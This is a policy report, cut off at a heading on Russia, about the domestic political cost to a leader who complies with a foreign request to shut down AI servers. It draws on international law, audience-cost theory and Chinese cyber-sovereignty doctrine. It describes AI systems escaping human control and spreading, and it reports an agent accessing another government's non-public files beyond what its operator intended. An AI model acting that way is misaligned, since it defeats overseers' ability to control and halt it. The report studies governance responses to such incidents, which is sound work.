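# Sovereignty and the domestic political cost of complying with a foreign request to shut down AI systems

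## What a foreign shutdown request asks of a leader

In a shutdown request, one or more governments or an international body ask a state to suspend computers or an AI system on its territory. The state has no general duty to comply, so the outcome depends heavily on the leader who receives the request. That leader has to weigh the danger against the economic loss and the political damage at home, where people may see compliance as submission to a foreign power.

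Throughout, suppose that state A detects an AI system acting out of control on servers in state B and asks B to cut power to those servers within hours.

Gruetzemacher's *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the 2026 International AI Safety Report's definition of "out of control", in which general-purpose AI systems are operating outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. Other writers use the term more broadly, so A and B could disagree about whether B is facing a loss-of-control incident. The deadline of hours reflects how the system might spread. Shutting down an AI system inside data centres is technically fairly simple, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), but stopping one that has spread widely across personal computers would be much harder. A also cannot simply contain the system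 itself. Gruetzemacher writes that containing a system that is entrenched around the world will require either coordination or the unilateral violation of other nations' sovereignty.

A much milder cross-border incident occurred in June 2026, when an agent run by the American company OpenAI got into non-public files of an Australian government health statistics site and wrote files to an internal server, according to ABC News' *'Extreme concern'* (2026). OpenAI found the intrusion in August and notified Australian officials on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained directly to the company's chief executive. Australia did not need another government to cut anyone's power, so the case is little evidence of how a leader would answer such a request. But it does show that one country's AI system can enter another government's computers without its operator intending it, and that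 months can pass before the victim is told. The United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), so those two governments may soon have a way to send each other shutdown requests.

### Why B's leader might refuse

The simplest reason is that B may not believe A. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman et al., 2025) found that governments lack a common framework for analysing such incidents and a clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. B's experts could examine A's evidence in good faith and see an ordinary cyberattack or a software fault.

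B's leader may accept that something is wrong and still doubt A's motives. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how strong such suspicion can be. It describes a two-hour crisis exercise, run four times, in which current and former US officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and in the first round nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried it out and were spreading worldwide. Players who suspected China spoke of an act of war and of pre-empting Chinese moves around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to cooperate quickly with China to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to do both. B's leader would face the same problem on receiving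 a shutdown request, because a rival that wanted to cripple B's computing before an attack might send exactly the same request.

A shutdown would also cause economic loss. The players expected their emergency measures to do serious secondary damage but could not say how much. Shutting down one data centre is a smaller matter than a national shutdown, but hospitals, banks and ministries may all rent space on its servers.

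The fourth reason to refuse is the political cost at home. A leader who believes the warning, can bear the loss and trusts A's motives well enough may still refuse because complying would look like submission. The rest of this report is about that reason. It hardly figured in the exercises that Smith and colleagues describe, in which players advised an American president about an attack on the United States, not about a foreign government's request. Players in two of the four runs did discuss the public, but they worried about panic and citizens taking matters into their own hands.

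In a real crisis, it would be hard to tell whether a leader refused a shutdown request because the evidence was thin or because complying would look weak. A leader who fears looking weak has a strong incentive to say that the evidence is thin, so a government's public explanation is a poor guide to its actual reason.

A willing leader also needs a lawful way to comply, and may not have an obvious one. In South Korea, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), the head of any central administrative agency can require developers, providers and users to activate an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The country's newer AI act, in force since January 2026, adds no power to halt a running system. China's rules grew out of information control, and their stop provisions serve that purpose. One suspends only the access of users who repeatedly enter unlawful material.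 A determined government could probably find some other emergency power, but it would have to do so within hours and defend the choice afterwards.

### Sovereignty, non-intervention and the Security Council

Sovereignty is a state's supreme authority over its own territory. Three paragraphs of Article 2 of the UN Charter protect it. Article 2(1) bases the organisation on the sovereign equality of its members. Article 2(4) prohibits them from threatening or using force against any state's territorial integrity or political independence. Article 2(7) bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except for enforcement measures under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to the peace.

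Article 2(7) limits the UN and does not govern what A may do to B. The rule between states is non-intervention, which bars them from coercing one another in matters that each is free to decide for itself. It is part of customary international law, the rules that arise from what states consistently do and accept as binding. Without coercion there is no breach, so A may ask for a shutdown as long as B remains free to refuse. A threat to bomb the data centre falls under Article 2(4), which bans the threat or use of force. Lawyers disagree about many of the cases in between, such as threats of sanctions or remote sabotage of the servers.

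A leader who agrees to the request therefore gives up no legal right. B's government is exercising its sovereignty when it orders its own engineers to cut the power. The law allows B to refuse on grounds of sovereignty but doesn't require it to. A could even argue that the law supports complying, because due diligence obliges a state not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states. Governments dispute how far that duty applies online, but once A has handed over its evidence, B can hardly claim it didn't know.

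The Security Council could turn the request into an order. Article 39 lets it determine that a threat to the peace exists, and under Article 25 all members agree to carry out its decisions. Article 40 allows it to call for provisional measures that keep a situation from getting worse, which is perhaps the closest fit for a temporary shutdown during an investigation. Article 41 covers measures short of force. Its examples include the complete or partial interruption of radio and "other means of communication", so the Council could tell every member to cut its data links with B. The list is open-ended and can be read as allowing a direct order to shut down a data centre, though the drafters of 1945 did not have this in mind. Article 42 permits force if those measures would be inadequate. Short of military action, B's own officials would still have to carry out the order, and its leader would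 have to explain it.

The voting rules are the larger obstacle. A Security Council decision needs nine of fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only on decisions about peaceful settlement, where the Council can recommend but not compel. A permanent member can therefore block any Chapter VII order against itself, and may do the same for an ally. The General Assembly has no veto, but it can only make recommendations, and those on peace and security need a two-thirds majority.

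The Council need not be slow, since Article 28 requires it to be able to function continuously, but its members may not agree. *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reports that when the Council discussed AI in September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio warned of systems that escape human control, a danger that no state can contain alone. China called for shared global governance, but the United States opposed it. *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejecting any "new global governance structure" to constrain the technology.

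### Two costs that are easy to confuse

A leader's domestic audience is the people at home who can reward or punish the leader: voters, party elites, the military, the security services or an organised public. They can punish a leader for two different things.

An audience cost is the support a leader loses by making a public threat or commitment and then not carrying it out. Suppose B's leader declares on television that no foreign government will ever switch off a computer in B, and two days later cuts the power at A's request. Some citizens who had no objection to the shutdown will think less of the leader for breaking the promise. Formal models of crisis bargaining deal mostly with this cost.

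The cost of giving way is the support a leader loses for being seen to yield to a foreign state, whether or not the leader had promised to resist. Suppose B's leader has said nothing about a shutdown. A's president demands one in a speech, B shuts down the AI systems that evening, and the opposition in B calls it a surrender. B's leader loses support despite having broken no promise.

B's leader can avoid an audience cost by keeping quiet, but the political cost of giving way depends partly on how A asks and whether it asks in public. A private request might spare the leader both costs, provided that B can pass the outage off as maintenance and nobody in A leaks the story. The two costs can also add up, because a loud public demand tempts the leader to vow defiance, and complying after such a vow does more political damage than complying before it.

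### Four forms of the request

B's engineers would do the same thing however the request arrived. The cases differ in who asks, what the asking state does on its own territory, and how the governments present the decision.

In a demand from a rival, a state that B's public regards as an opponent calls on B to cut the power and offers nothing in return. In a joint request, A and B announce the measure together as a shared decision, so B's leader appears to have helped make it. In a reciprocal request, A also takes the same or an equivalent measure, such as switching off a comparable data centre of its own. A multilateral request comes from or through an international body, such as the Security Council, or a broad group of states.

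These forms can overlap, and each alternative to the bare demand has a drawback. A joint announcement requires B's agreement beforehand, and the two governments may not have the hours needed to reach it. If the system runs only in B, a reciprocal shutdown of servers in A does nothing to contain it, so A would be accepting a real economic loss purely to make compliance easier for B's government to defend at home. A multilateral request takes the longest to assemble, and B's nationalists can always say that A is hiding behind the international body.

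Any of the three may plausibly do B's leader less political damage than a rival's demand would, but a hostile public could also see a joint announcement as collusion with the enemy, and a vote by many states as humiliation before a larger audience. We can't determine by argument alone which view would prevail.

### How a survey experiment works, and what other evidence can add

Real crises are a poor guide to how severely leaders are punished at home for yielding to foreign demands. Leaders who expect severe punishment usually do not yield, so those who do are disproportionately leaders who expected little. A survey experiment avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to read different versions of a story and comparing their answers.

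To study this scenario, a researcher might recruit 2,000 citizens of B. Everyone reads that an AI system is out of control in a data centre and that their leader has cut the power. A randomly chosen half also read that A demanded the shutdown, while the other half read that A and B decided on it together. All participants then say whether they approve of how the leader handled it. Random assignment should make the two groups similar on average in age, party and nationalism, so a gap in approval larger than chance would produce can be attributed to the one sentence that differed.

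In an invented example, 48% of a group of 1,000 people approve after the demand, and 60% of another group of 1,000 approve after the joint decision. The estimated effect is 12 percentage points. Its standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is √[(0.48 × 0.52)/1,000 + (0.60 × 0.40)/1,000], or about 2.2 points. The usual 95% margin is roughly twice that, so the effect plausibly lies between about 8 and 16 points. With only 250 people in each group, the margin grows to almost 9 points, and a real difference of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

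The survey evidence is limited because respondents are judging an imaginary crisis with nothing at stake, and no opposition politician is telling them what to think of it. In an authoritarian state, some respondents may hide their views, and the leader may most fear the anger of generals, whom online surveys do not reach.

Other kinds of evidence fill some of these gaps. Theory can show under what assumptions a leader would refuse a request they believe is justified, but not how large the political cost of complying would be in a particular country. Official texts show which principles a government has publicly committed to, and so what compliance would appear to contradict, but they are a weak guide to what that government would do with a few hours to decide. Survey experiments can isolate the effect of who makes the request and how, but they don't show whether the resulting disapproval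 would have consequences for the leader. Polls measure how many people hold a view at a given moment, but not which feature of a request produced it. Case histories involve real leaders who could lose office, but any two cases differ in so many ways that nobody can be sure which difference mattered.

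## Theory: why giving way can cost a leader support

Political scientists' standard model of why leaders find it hard to back down in a crisis deals almost entirely with broken promises. It only partly applies to a shutdown request, because B's leader may not have promised anything.

### Fearon's model, step by step

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, treats a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which holding out hurts both sides and the first to give up loses. Two states dispute a prize. At any moment, each leader can quit, attack, or escalate by standing firm in public a little longer. If one leader quits, the other state takes the prize. If either attacks, each state gets what it expects from a war. A leader who quits also incurs an audience cost, which grows as the public confrontation goes on.

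Here the two states are disputing whether the servers in B stay on. A's president escalates by repeating the demand on television or moving warships, and B's leader escalates by vowing to refuse. Suppose that war would mean a loss of 30 for B's leader, counting both national and political losses, and that the audience cost of backing down rises by 5 a day. Backing down on day two means a loss of 10, far less than war. On day six the two losses are equal. After that, B's leader would rather fight than switch off the servers, even though the AI system is no less dangerous than it was on the first day.

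Getting locked in quickly can be an advantage. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, works through a simple case in which each side knows the other's costs. Suppose A's leader also loses 30 from a war, but A's audience cost rises by only 2 a day, so A is not locked in until day 15. A knows that B will never quit after day six, and that waiting until then would only raise A's audience cost for backing down. A therefore drops the demand at once. In Fearon's full model, each leader knows their own cost of war but has to guess the other's. Standing firm is then evidence that a leader isn't bluffing, because a bluffer has more reason to drop out early. It is also dangerous, because both leaders may lock themselves in before either has learned enough, and fight a war that neither wanted at the start.

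Fearon concluded that the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to back down. Özyurt shows that this depends on what the two sides believe about each other. His model includes some leaders who never back down, perhaps because they think nobody at home would ratify a concession, and ordinary leaders can imitate them. With the costs above, a prize worth 20, and each side seeing a 10% chance that the other is one of these stubborn leaders, A gives in immediately with a probability of 75% in Özyurt's equilibrium. If each side instead sees a 50% chance of this, B may give in immediately, with a probability of 30%, because everyone expects an ordinary leader in A to give in sooner, so A gains a reputation for stubbornness faster by holding out. Greater exposure to punishment at home can therefore weaken a leader's bargaining position.

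### What the model leaves out

B's leader has only hours. If the audience cost grows by 5 a day, it reaches little more than 1 in a six-hour crisis. A single reckless speech could create a large audience cost in minutes, because the cost depends on how far the leader has escalated in public. But a leader who has made no promise has none to break, so Fearon's audience cost is zero.

Fearon recognised that conceding has its own price. *The Cost of Empty Threats* (Snyder and Borghard 2011) quotes his distinction between "the domestic and international price for conceding the issues at stake" and the costs that build up during a crisis. He assumes that price is the same whenever the leader concedes, and his analysis concentrates on the costs that grow. The cost of giving way is mostly part of the fixed price, but it still brings lock-in forward. If conceding costs B's leader 14 at any time, on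 top of the 5 a day, the total passes 30 early on day four, almost three days sooner than it would otherwise.

Citizens may punish a leader for complying, even if the leader promised them nothing, because they care about their country's status and see obeying a rival as accepting a lower one. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that anyone who declines a public invitation to play chicken has already played. A's public demand puts B's leader in this position before the leader has responded. A related but simpler explanation is that people feel humiliated and want someone to blame, whether or not their country's status has changed.

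Citizens may also conclude that their leader is incompetent. Most can't evaluate forensic evidence about an AI system, but they can see that a foreign government spotted the danger before their own agencies did. Finally, people often resist pressure because a threat to take away a choice makes that choice more attractive, an effect psychologists call reactance. Some of B's citizens might want to keep the servers running because A asked for them to be shut down.

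The four explanations suggest different remedies. If people object to the loss of status, A could help by shutting down equivalent servers of its own. If the problem is perceived incompetence, a joint announcement crediting B's engineers would help more. Reactance should depend on A's tone, so a polite request may avoid most of it. But people who care about rank could still see a courteous demand from a rival as an order. In practice, all four probably operate together, and theory alone can't establish how much each contributes.

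### Do leaders really pay?

Snyder and Borghard searched the history of crises since 1945 for audience costs and found hardly any. They found no clear-cut case of the strongest evidence, a public that opposed military action before its leader threatened it and then punished the leader for not following through. Leaders usually kept their threats vague enough to back out of, and publics cared more about whether a policy was good than about whether it matched an earlier speech.

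The 1956 Suez crisis is their most striking example. After Egypt nationalised the Suez Canal and Israel invaded the Sinai, Britain and France gave both sides 12 hours to pull back from the canal and demanded that Egypt let their troops in. Egypt refused. The two governments bombed Egyptian airfields and landed a small force, then stopped within days when the United States threatened to cut off Britain's access to dollars. The British prime minister, Anthony Eden, had issued a clear ultimatum, failed to enforce it and yielded to foreign pressure. Yet in a poll taken a few days after the ceasefire, 53% agreed with Eden's handling of the crisis, and in December 53% thought Britain was right to accept the ceasefire, against 34% who wanted the operation to continue. Eden resigned in January for health reasons, though some hawks in his party may have encouraged him to go, and the Conservatives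 increased their majority at the next election.

The ultimatum had not been popular with British voters to begin with. In September, 49% had opposed threatening to send troops and 34% had supported it. Suez suggests that when the public dislikes what a leader is giving up, the leader can lose little support either for backing down from a threat (the audience cost) or for giving way to foreign pressure. B's leader might likewise lose little support if the servers belonged to an unpopular company. The comparison is limited, however, because the pressure on Eden came from an ally.

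During the Iran hostage crisis, Americans were angry about national weakness before President Jimmy Carter threatened military action. Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran in November 1979, and Carter's approval rating at first rose from 32% to 61%. On 8 April 1980, 71% of Americans told pollsters that Iran's ruler had the United States at his mercy and was making it look weak and helpless. Nine days later, Carter threatened military action if sanctions failed. He lost the election that November, although only 8% of voters named the hostages as the main influence on their choice. Snyder and Borghard found no direct complaints that his actions had fallen short of his threats, but they concede that no poll had asked about this.

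Marc Trachtenberg, a historian, was similarly sceptical in *Audience Costs* (2012), which examined great-power crises that involved at least one democracy and ended without war. According to Slantchev's summary in *Audience Costs Theory and Its Audiences*, Trachtenberg argues that democratic leaders do not create audience costs on purpose, that their opponents ignore such costs when they do arise, and that other factors explain the outcomes better.

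Slantchev replies that leaders try to avoid audience costs by making vague threats, negotiating in secret and blurring the terms of settlements, which would be wasted effort if the public forgave broken commitments. If so, the historical record suffers from selection bias, which survey experiments are designed to avoid. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes get caught in an empty threat, and historians can then see what happens to them. This is fair, but the leaders who get caught may well be those who had the least to lose. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Still Looking for Audience Costs*, share the sceptics' doubts about the theory but are unconvinced by their evidence, because they think reconstructing decisions from the historical record is a poor way to detect audience costs.

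The two sides also interpret some of the same events differently. In 1959 the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, published his correspondence with China about their disputed border. There was a public outcry, India refused concessions, and the two countries went to war in 1962. Slantchev thinks the governments might have settled the dispute privately, but publication made that impossible. Snyder and Borghard say that Nehru was a hardliner throughout and that Indians objected to Chinese encroachment, not to the prospect of Nehru breaking his word. This disagreement matters less for B's leader than it may seem, because on either reading Indians would have resented a concession to China, and publication told them that China was asking for one.

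Slantchev also cites one of Trachtenberg's own cases. In 1911 the German foreign secretary, Alfred von Kiderlen-Wächter, stirred up nationalist feeling during a confrontation with France over Morocco, and the German government suffered serious political damage at home for accepting what looked like a humiliating defeat. Even in this case, nobody can separate anger at the empty threat from anger at the retreat.

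I'd not rest much on any single one of these cases.

Together, though, these studies suggest that leaders in real crises have seldom lost much support for failing to carry out a threat, and that wounded national honour has mattered more. The studies also mostly cover leaders who made threats, whereas B's leader has received one.

Miller's *You've Got to Know When to Fold 'Em* (2015) comes closer to B's position. It examines what happened to leaders who gave in to compellent threats, which are meant to make a state do something rather than deter it. Across more than 9,000 observations from 1919 to 1999, backing down generally raised both the leader's probability of losing office and the risk that another state would target the country in a later crisis. Miller's statistical model allows for the influence of domestic and international politics on each other. But a leader who yields to a threat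 often gives up territory or money, so the result probably combines the effect of giving way with anger over the material loss.

### Who can punish a leader who has no voters to fear

*Autocratic Audience Costs* (Weeks 2008) sets out three conditions for audience costs. Some group at home must be able and willing to act together against the leader. That group must think that backing down after a threat is worse than conceding without making one. Foreign governments must also be able to see that the leader is vulnerable, or that vulnerability adds no credibility to the threat.

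The first condition is hard to meet in a dictatorship. Officials who want to remove the leader are safe only if enough others join them, and each has to guess what the rest will do. A leader who controls the secret police can find plotters before they organize. Officials also have much less reason to act if they would lose their own posts along with the leader. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev did not control the KGB, the Soviet security service. The men who removed him in 1964 acted only when they were sure of its support, and nearly all top officials kept their posts afterwards.

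Weeks therefore expects audience costs in stable one-party states, in military juntas and in monarchies where the ruling family can replace the king. She does not expect them under personalist rulers such as Saddam Hussein or Kim Il Sung, who controlled both the security services and appointments. New regimes, including new democracies, also have trouble generating audience costs, because outsiders can't yet tell whether anyone can remove the leader. In her statistical tests, democracies were not significantly better than most autocracies at making their threats believable.

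Only part of this applies to the cost of giving way. The group at home must still be able to act against the leader, but it has to resent submission rather than broken threats. Nobody abroad needs to see the danger. If a general is planning to depose B's leader for obeying a foreign power, the leader may refuse A's request even though A's diplomats believe they are dealing with an unchallenged dictator.

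A small chance of punishment may also be enough to deter a leader from giving way. Slantchev notes that autocrats tend to suffer more severely than elected leaders when they lose power. If losing office is ten times as bad for a dictator, who faces prison or death, then a 2% risk of a coup should deter the dictator as much as a 20% risk of electoral defeat deters an elected leader.

### When the cost of giving way decides the matter

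A simple rule shows how this cost competes with the danger. B's leader complies if

p × L > C + S

where p is the probability of a disaster that the shutdown would prevent, L is the loss if it happens, C is the material cost of the shutdown and S is the cost of giving way. All three costs are as the leader counts them, and the numbers below are purely illustrative.

Suppose L is 100, C is 6 and S is 14. The leader then complies only if p, the leader's estimate of the probability of disaster, is above 20%. If a different form of request cuts S to 4, the threshold falls to 10%, and if S were zero it would be 6%. S therefore determines whether the leader complies when p is between 6% and 20%. Below 6% the leader would refuse even if S were zero, and above 20% the leader complies despite the humiliation.

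This range depends on the size of the disaster. If L is 1,000, S matters only for probabilities between 0.6% and 2%, and a leader who sees a 5% chance of catastrophe should comply with even an insulting demand. But L is the loss to B as B's leader sees it. Suppose the runaway system is attacking hospitals in A and B's leader counts that as a loss of only 15. Then no probability is high enough to justify complying, because C and S together come to 20. If S were cut to 4, complying would be justified only at a probability of at least two-thirds.

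The rule also assumes that the shutdown works. If the system has already copied itself elsewhere and cutting the power removes only half the risk, the threshold doubles from 20% to 40%. An earlier vow to resist also raises the threshold. Two days of public defiance, at 5 a day, would raise it from the original 20% to 30%.

Refusing can also lose a leader support. If B's leader ignores a warning and the disaster happens, the public may never forgive the refusal. The leader faces this blame, R, only if disaster follows a refusal, so the rule becomes p × (L + R) > C + S. With R at 100, the threshold for the original demand falls from 20% to 10%, the same reduction as when S dropped to 4. In principle, making a refusal harder to defend can lower the threshold as much as making compliance easier.

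Blame is a less reliable incentive than these numbers imply. The leader bears S soon after the shutdown. R comes later, if at all, and a leader who expects to be out of office by then may discount it. A successful shutdown also removes the evidence that it was necessary. Citizens see an outage and a foreign demand but no catastrophe, so critics can say that the leader gave in to a false alarm.

A leader also has to estimate p, and officials may disagree about it. If some say 5% and others 25%, S gives the leader a motive to believe the lower figure. S can therefore affect the decision by lowering the leader's estimate of p before anyone applies the rule.

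### Asking quietly

In Fearon's model, everything happens in public. Kurizaki's *Efficient Secrecy* (2007) gives both governments a domestic audience and lets the state making a threat choose whether to make it publicly or privately. A public threat makes it politically damaging for either leader to back down. A private threat is less credible, because the sender has staked less on it, but the target can concede without its own citizens finding out. Under some conditions, the private threat works just as well. Slantchev adds that the leaders may settle for less in private, since neither has to justify the outcome to a wider public. He also cites an example from Fearon's own article, in which Britain's open troop movements in 1755 made it harder for both the British and the French to back down.

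A could therefore raise its chance of success by sending B the evidence confidentially, but the exchange might leak. Suppose B's leader loses 14 in support by complying openly, nothing by complying in secret, and 28 if the secret gets out, because the leader then looks both weak and deceitful. Secrecy is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below one half. A Tufts University account of a talk on the diplomacy over Ukraine described how prolonged secrecy can leave domestic audiences feeling blindsided and invite strategic leaks, some of them false. Negotiations that last a few hours leave less time for leaks, but customers will quickly notice if a large data centre shuts down.

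Another drawback of secrecy is that nobody can hold B's leader responsible for ignoring a warning they don't know A sent. If a private request cuts S to 4 but also cuts R from 100 to zero, the threshold is 10%. That is the same as for a public demand with S at 14 and R at 100, so in this example A gains nothing by being discreet. A could do better by asking privately and making clear that its warning would become public after a disaster, which would keep S at 4 and R at 100 and lower the threshold to 5%. But B's leader might hear this condition as blackmail, and so would B's public if it leaked.

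### Terms that the leader can defend at home

Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) describes negotiation as a two-level game. Governments bargain with each other at one level, while each leader has to win acceptance at home at the other, whether from a parliament, a party or the army. Putnam calls the set of agreements that would win this acceptance a leader's win-set, and two governments can reach a deal only where their win-sets overlap.

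B's win-set may include a joint announcement of a shutdown but not a bare demand for the same shutdown. A can therefore sometimes get the shutdown it wants by changing only the terms around it. B's leader has a reason to exaggerate the difficulty, because plausibly claiming that the generals would never accept a bare demand may win a concession. A will find it hard to tell within a few hours whether the constraint is real or a bargaining tactic.

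Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn, where West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let domestic oil prices rise. He argues that each government would probably not have adopted its policy alone, and that the deal worked because influential people in each country already favoured the policy for domestic reasons and needed foreign pressure to help them get it adopted. B may also have people who already favour a shutdown, perhaps engineers who have been urging the ministry to cut the power since the first alarm. A request that lets them take the credit should be easier for B to accept than one that makes them look like A's agents.

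Laws and institutions may offer a more general way out. Schelling argued that laws and conventions against contests of nerve let people decline without losing face, because they give them an obvious reason other than fear. Glenn Snyder and Paul Diesing's *Conflict Among Nations* (1977), a study of twentieth-century crises, lists excuses that leaders have used for retreating. As Snyder and Borghard summarise them, leaders can say that they are deferring to neutral parties, that they are following a rule and not yielding to pressure, or that the case is unique and sets no precedent. B's leader could plausibly use all of these, and the last would be especially easy to use if no state had made such a request before.

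In theory, a graceful exit helps a leader partly by making compliance weaker evidence that the leader is a pushover. Suppose half of all leaders are pushovers, and 80% of pushovers but only 20% of firm leaders would obey a rival's demand. Anyone who sees B's leader obey should then put the chance that the leader is a pushover at 80%. Now suppose a treaty requires every state to suspend a system under certain conditions, and 90% of pushovers and 80% of firm leaders would comply. Compliance now raises the estimate only from 50% to 53%. People learn little from it about how the leader would respond to A's next demand, so citizens who worry about future bullying have less reason to object.

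This also suggests why yielding to a community of states might be less humiliating than yielding to one of them. A group that includes B's friends is less likely to be testing B's resolve, and following a rule that also binds A does not lower B's standing relative to A. The expectation of further demands matters for another reason. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace (2018)* models disputes as part of a continuing relationship, in which a country may accept a large audience cost today only if it expects a lasting peace afterwards. By the same logic, B's leader would find it easier to accept the audience cost of giving way once than every few months.

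An obvious weakness of the argument is that people may not believe the excuse. Snyder and Diesing include Eden's deference to President Eisenhower over Suez among their examples of deference to a neutral party, yet Eisenhower's government had just threatened Britain's currency. At a congress of the European powers in Berlin in 1878, Russia, isolated and close to war with Britain, gave up some of its gains from a war with the Ottoman Empire. The multilateral setting did not protect the Russian diplomat Pyotr Shuvalov. Russians could see the British threat behind the congress, and according to Slantchev, they blamed Shuvalov for the humiliation, which ruined his career.

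An international body will therefore give B's leader little protection from criticism at home if everyone knows that A wrote the resolution and is threatening to enforce it. A rule that existed before the crisis should work better, particularly if B helped write it and A has already obeyed it. But governments would have to agree on the rule while no particular country's servers were at stake.

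## Official texts: Chinese and Russian doctrines of cyber sovereignty

China and Russia have for many years publicly endorsed cyber sovereignty, the doctrine that a state has supreme authority over networks, data and computing on its territory. If B were either country, a nationalist critic could quote its official statements against a leader who complied with a shutdown request. An official who wanted to comply could also quote them, because they include duties towards other states.

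### China: from the internet to AI

China's government set out the doctrine in a 2010 white paper, a few months after Google stopped censoring its Chinese search results and moved the service to Hong Kong. In the text released by the state news agency Xinhua (2010), the government claimed jurisdiction over the internet within Chinese territory and called on others to respect China's "Internet sovereignty". In a later chapter, it described national internets as connected but belonging to different sovereignties, which should cooperate as equals and for mutual benefit (Xinhua, *Full Text*, 2010). It also wanted the United Nations to play a full part in running the internet, much of which American organisations then managed.

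President Xi Jinping turned this defence of China's own rules into a general principle at a conference in Wuzhen in December 2015. Xi (2015), in *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China*, derived cyber sovereignty from the sovereign equality of states in the UN Charter. He argued that each country may choose how to develop and regulate its internet, and that all should share in governing the internet without "one party calling the shots". He told countries not to interfere in one another's internal affairs, but also not to "engage in, connive at or support" cyber activities that undermine other countries' security. By that standard, a leader who knows that servers at home are attacking foreign hospitals and leaves them running is arguably conniving at the attacks.

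China set out the legal detail in two papers in October and December 2021, according to CCDCOE's *National position of the People's Republic of China (2021)*, a compilation by a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. The December paper, *China’s Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace*, defines sovereignty online as "internal supremacy and external independence" over the infrastructure, organisations, activities and data within a state's territory. In China's view, a state commits a wrongful act if it penetrates another state's networks without authorisation or disrupts its infrastructure. China would therefore regard it as unlawful for A to disable the servers in B remotely, even if the AI system was out of control. Britain, by contrast, does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a state can break in this way.

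A's evidence could also cause trouble, because A might have to admit to an intrusion in order to hand over anything convincing. A may know what is happening inside B's data centre only because its spies got in, and the December paper forbids that kind of espionage.

Two other passages help A. The first is China's version of the due diligence duty, which covers online activities that undermine other states' national security or interests. Under the second, a state may claim jurisdiction over online activity abroad that has a genuine and substantial connection to it, and may then seek help from other states "in the spirit of self-restraint, comity and reciprocity". Comity is the courtesy that states show to one another's laws without a strict obligation. If a company in A built the runaway system, or hospitals in A are its victims, A can make its request in almost the same terms that China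 has set out for its own requests.

Some of the December wording had appeared a year earlier in China Daily's *Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2020), a paper by Chinese research institutes. Scholars' language can evidently enter official doctrine within about a year, which matters to anyone who wants an AI emergency clause added.

The Chinese government extended the doctrine to AI from 2023. Its Ministry of Foreign Affairs states in the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, whatever their size, strength or social system. The ministry opposes using AI to intervene in other countries' internal affairs. It also opposes "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the AI supply chain, a phrase that fits American restrictions on chip exports. But it wants AI to remain always under human control, and it supports discussions within the UN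 on an international institution to govern AI.

The *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes the UN the main channel for digital governance and again calls for respect for national sovereignty. Its new proposal is for governments to share information about AI safety risks and develop an emergency response to them. Suspending a dangerous system would be one such response, although the plan contains no procedure for requesting a suspension.

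By July 2026 the preferred term was "digital sovereignty", which the Foreign Ministry spokesman Lin Jian called a key principle put forward by China, according to a report on a Fudan University website. The ministry says in *China's Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026) that this includes each country's right to choose its own AI technologies and products. It rejects rules that one country imposes on others and "small-circle governance" by a few, but it also proposes global standards and a system for testing how risky large AI models are. If such tests existed, B's leader could act on a result that no single rival had produced.

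Chinese technical bodies worry about losing control of AI, the same danger that a shutdown request would describe. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in the second edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework by TC260, the country's most influential AI standards body. The next edition, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), includes preventing loss of control in one of its five principles. In the preface, TC260 warns that AI has begun to improve itself and may develop faster than people can foresee or control. The government presents the series as a way to carry out the 2023 initiative, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

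B's leader could therefore justify a shutdown with a Chinese principle and never mention A. But the framework is guidance, not binding law. In CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng describes it as a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. The leader could cite it as a reason to cut the power but could not plausibly claim that it required doing so. China's general emergency system may be a firmer basis. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes that system as a foundation for handling AI catastrophes, including loss of control. Since the early 2000s, the system has combined contingency plans with standing institutions, procedures and laws.

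Chinese official statements on controlling AI leave open who would decide to shut a system down. China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council in July 2023 that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Some government's officials would have to press that button. Zhang probably meant each country's own, since the summary in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI* (2023) pairs human control with norms that respect national differences. Xi called in 2026 for measures to forestall loss of control, according to MIRI, and in July China hosted the signing of an agreement for a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to the Chinese trade weekly *网信产业动态周报* (2026), from 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心.

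### Russia: security from information as well as intrusion

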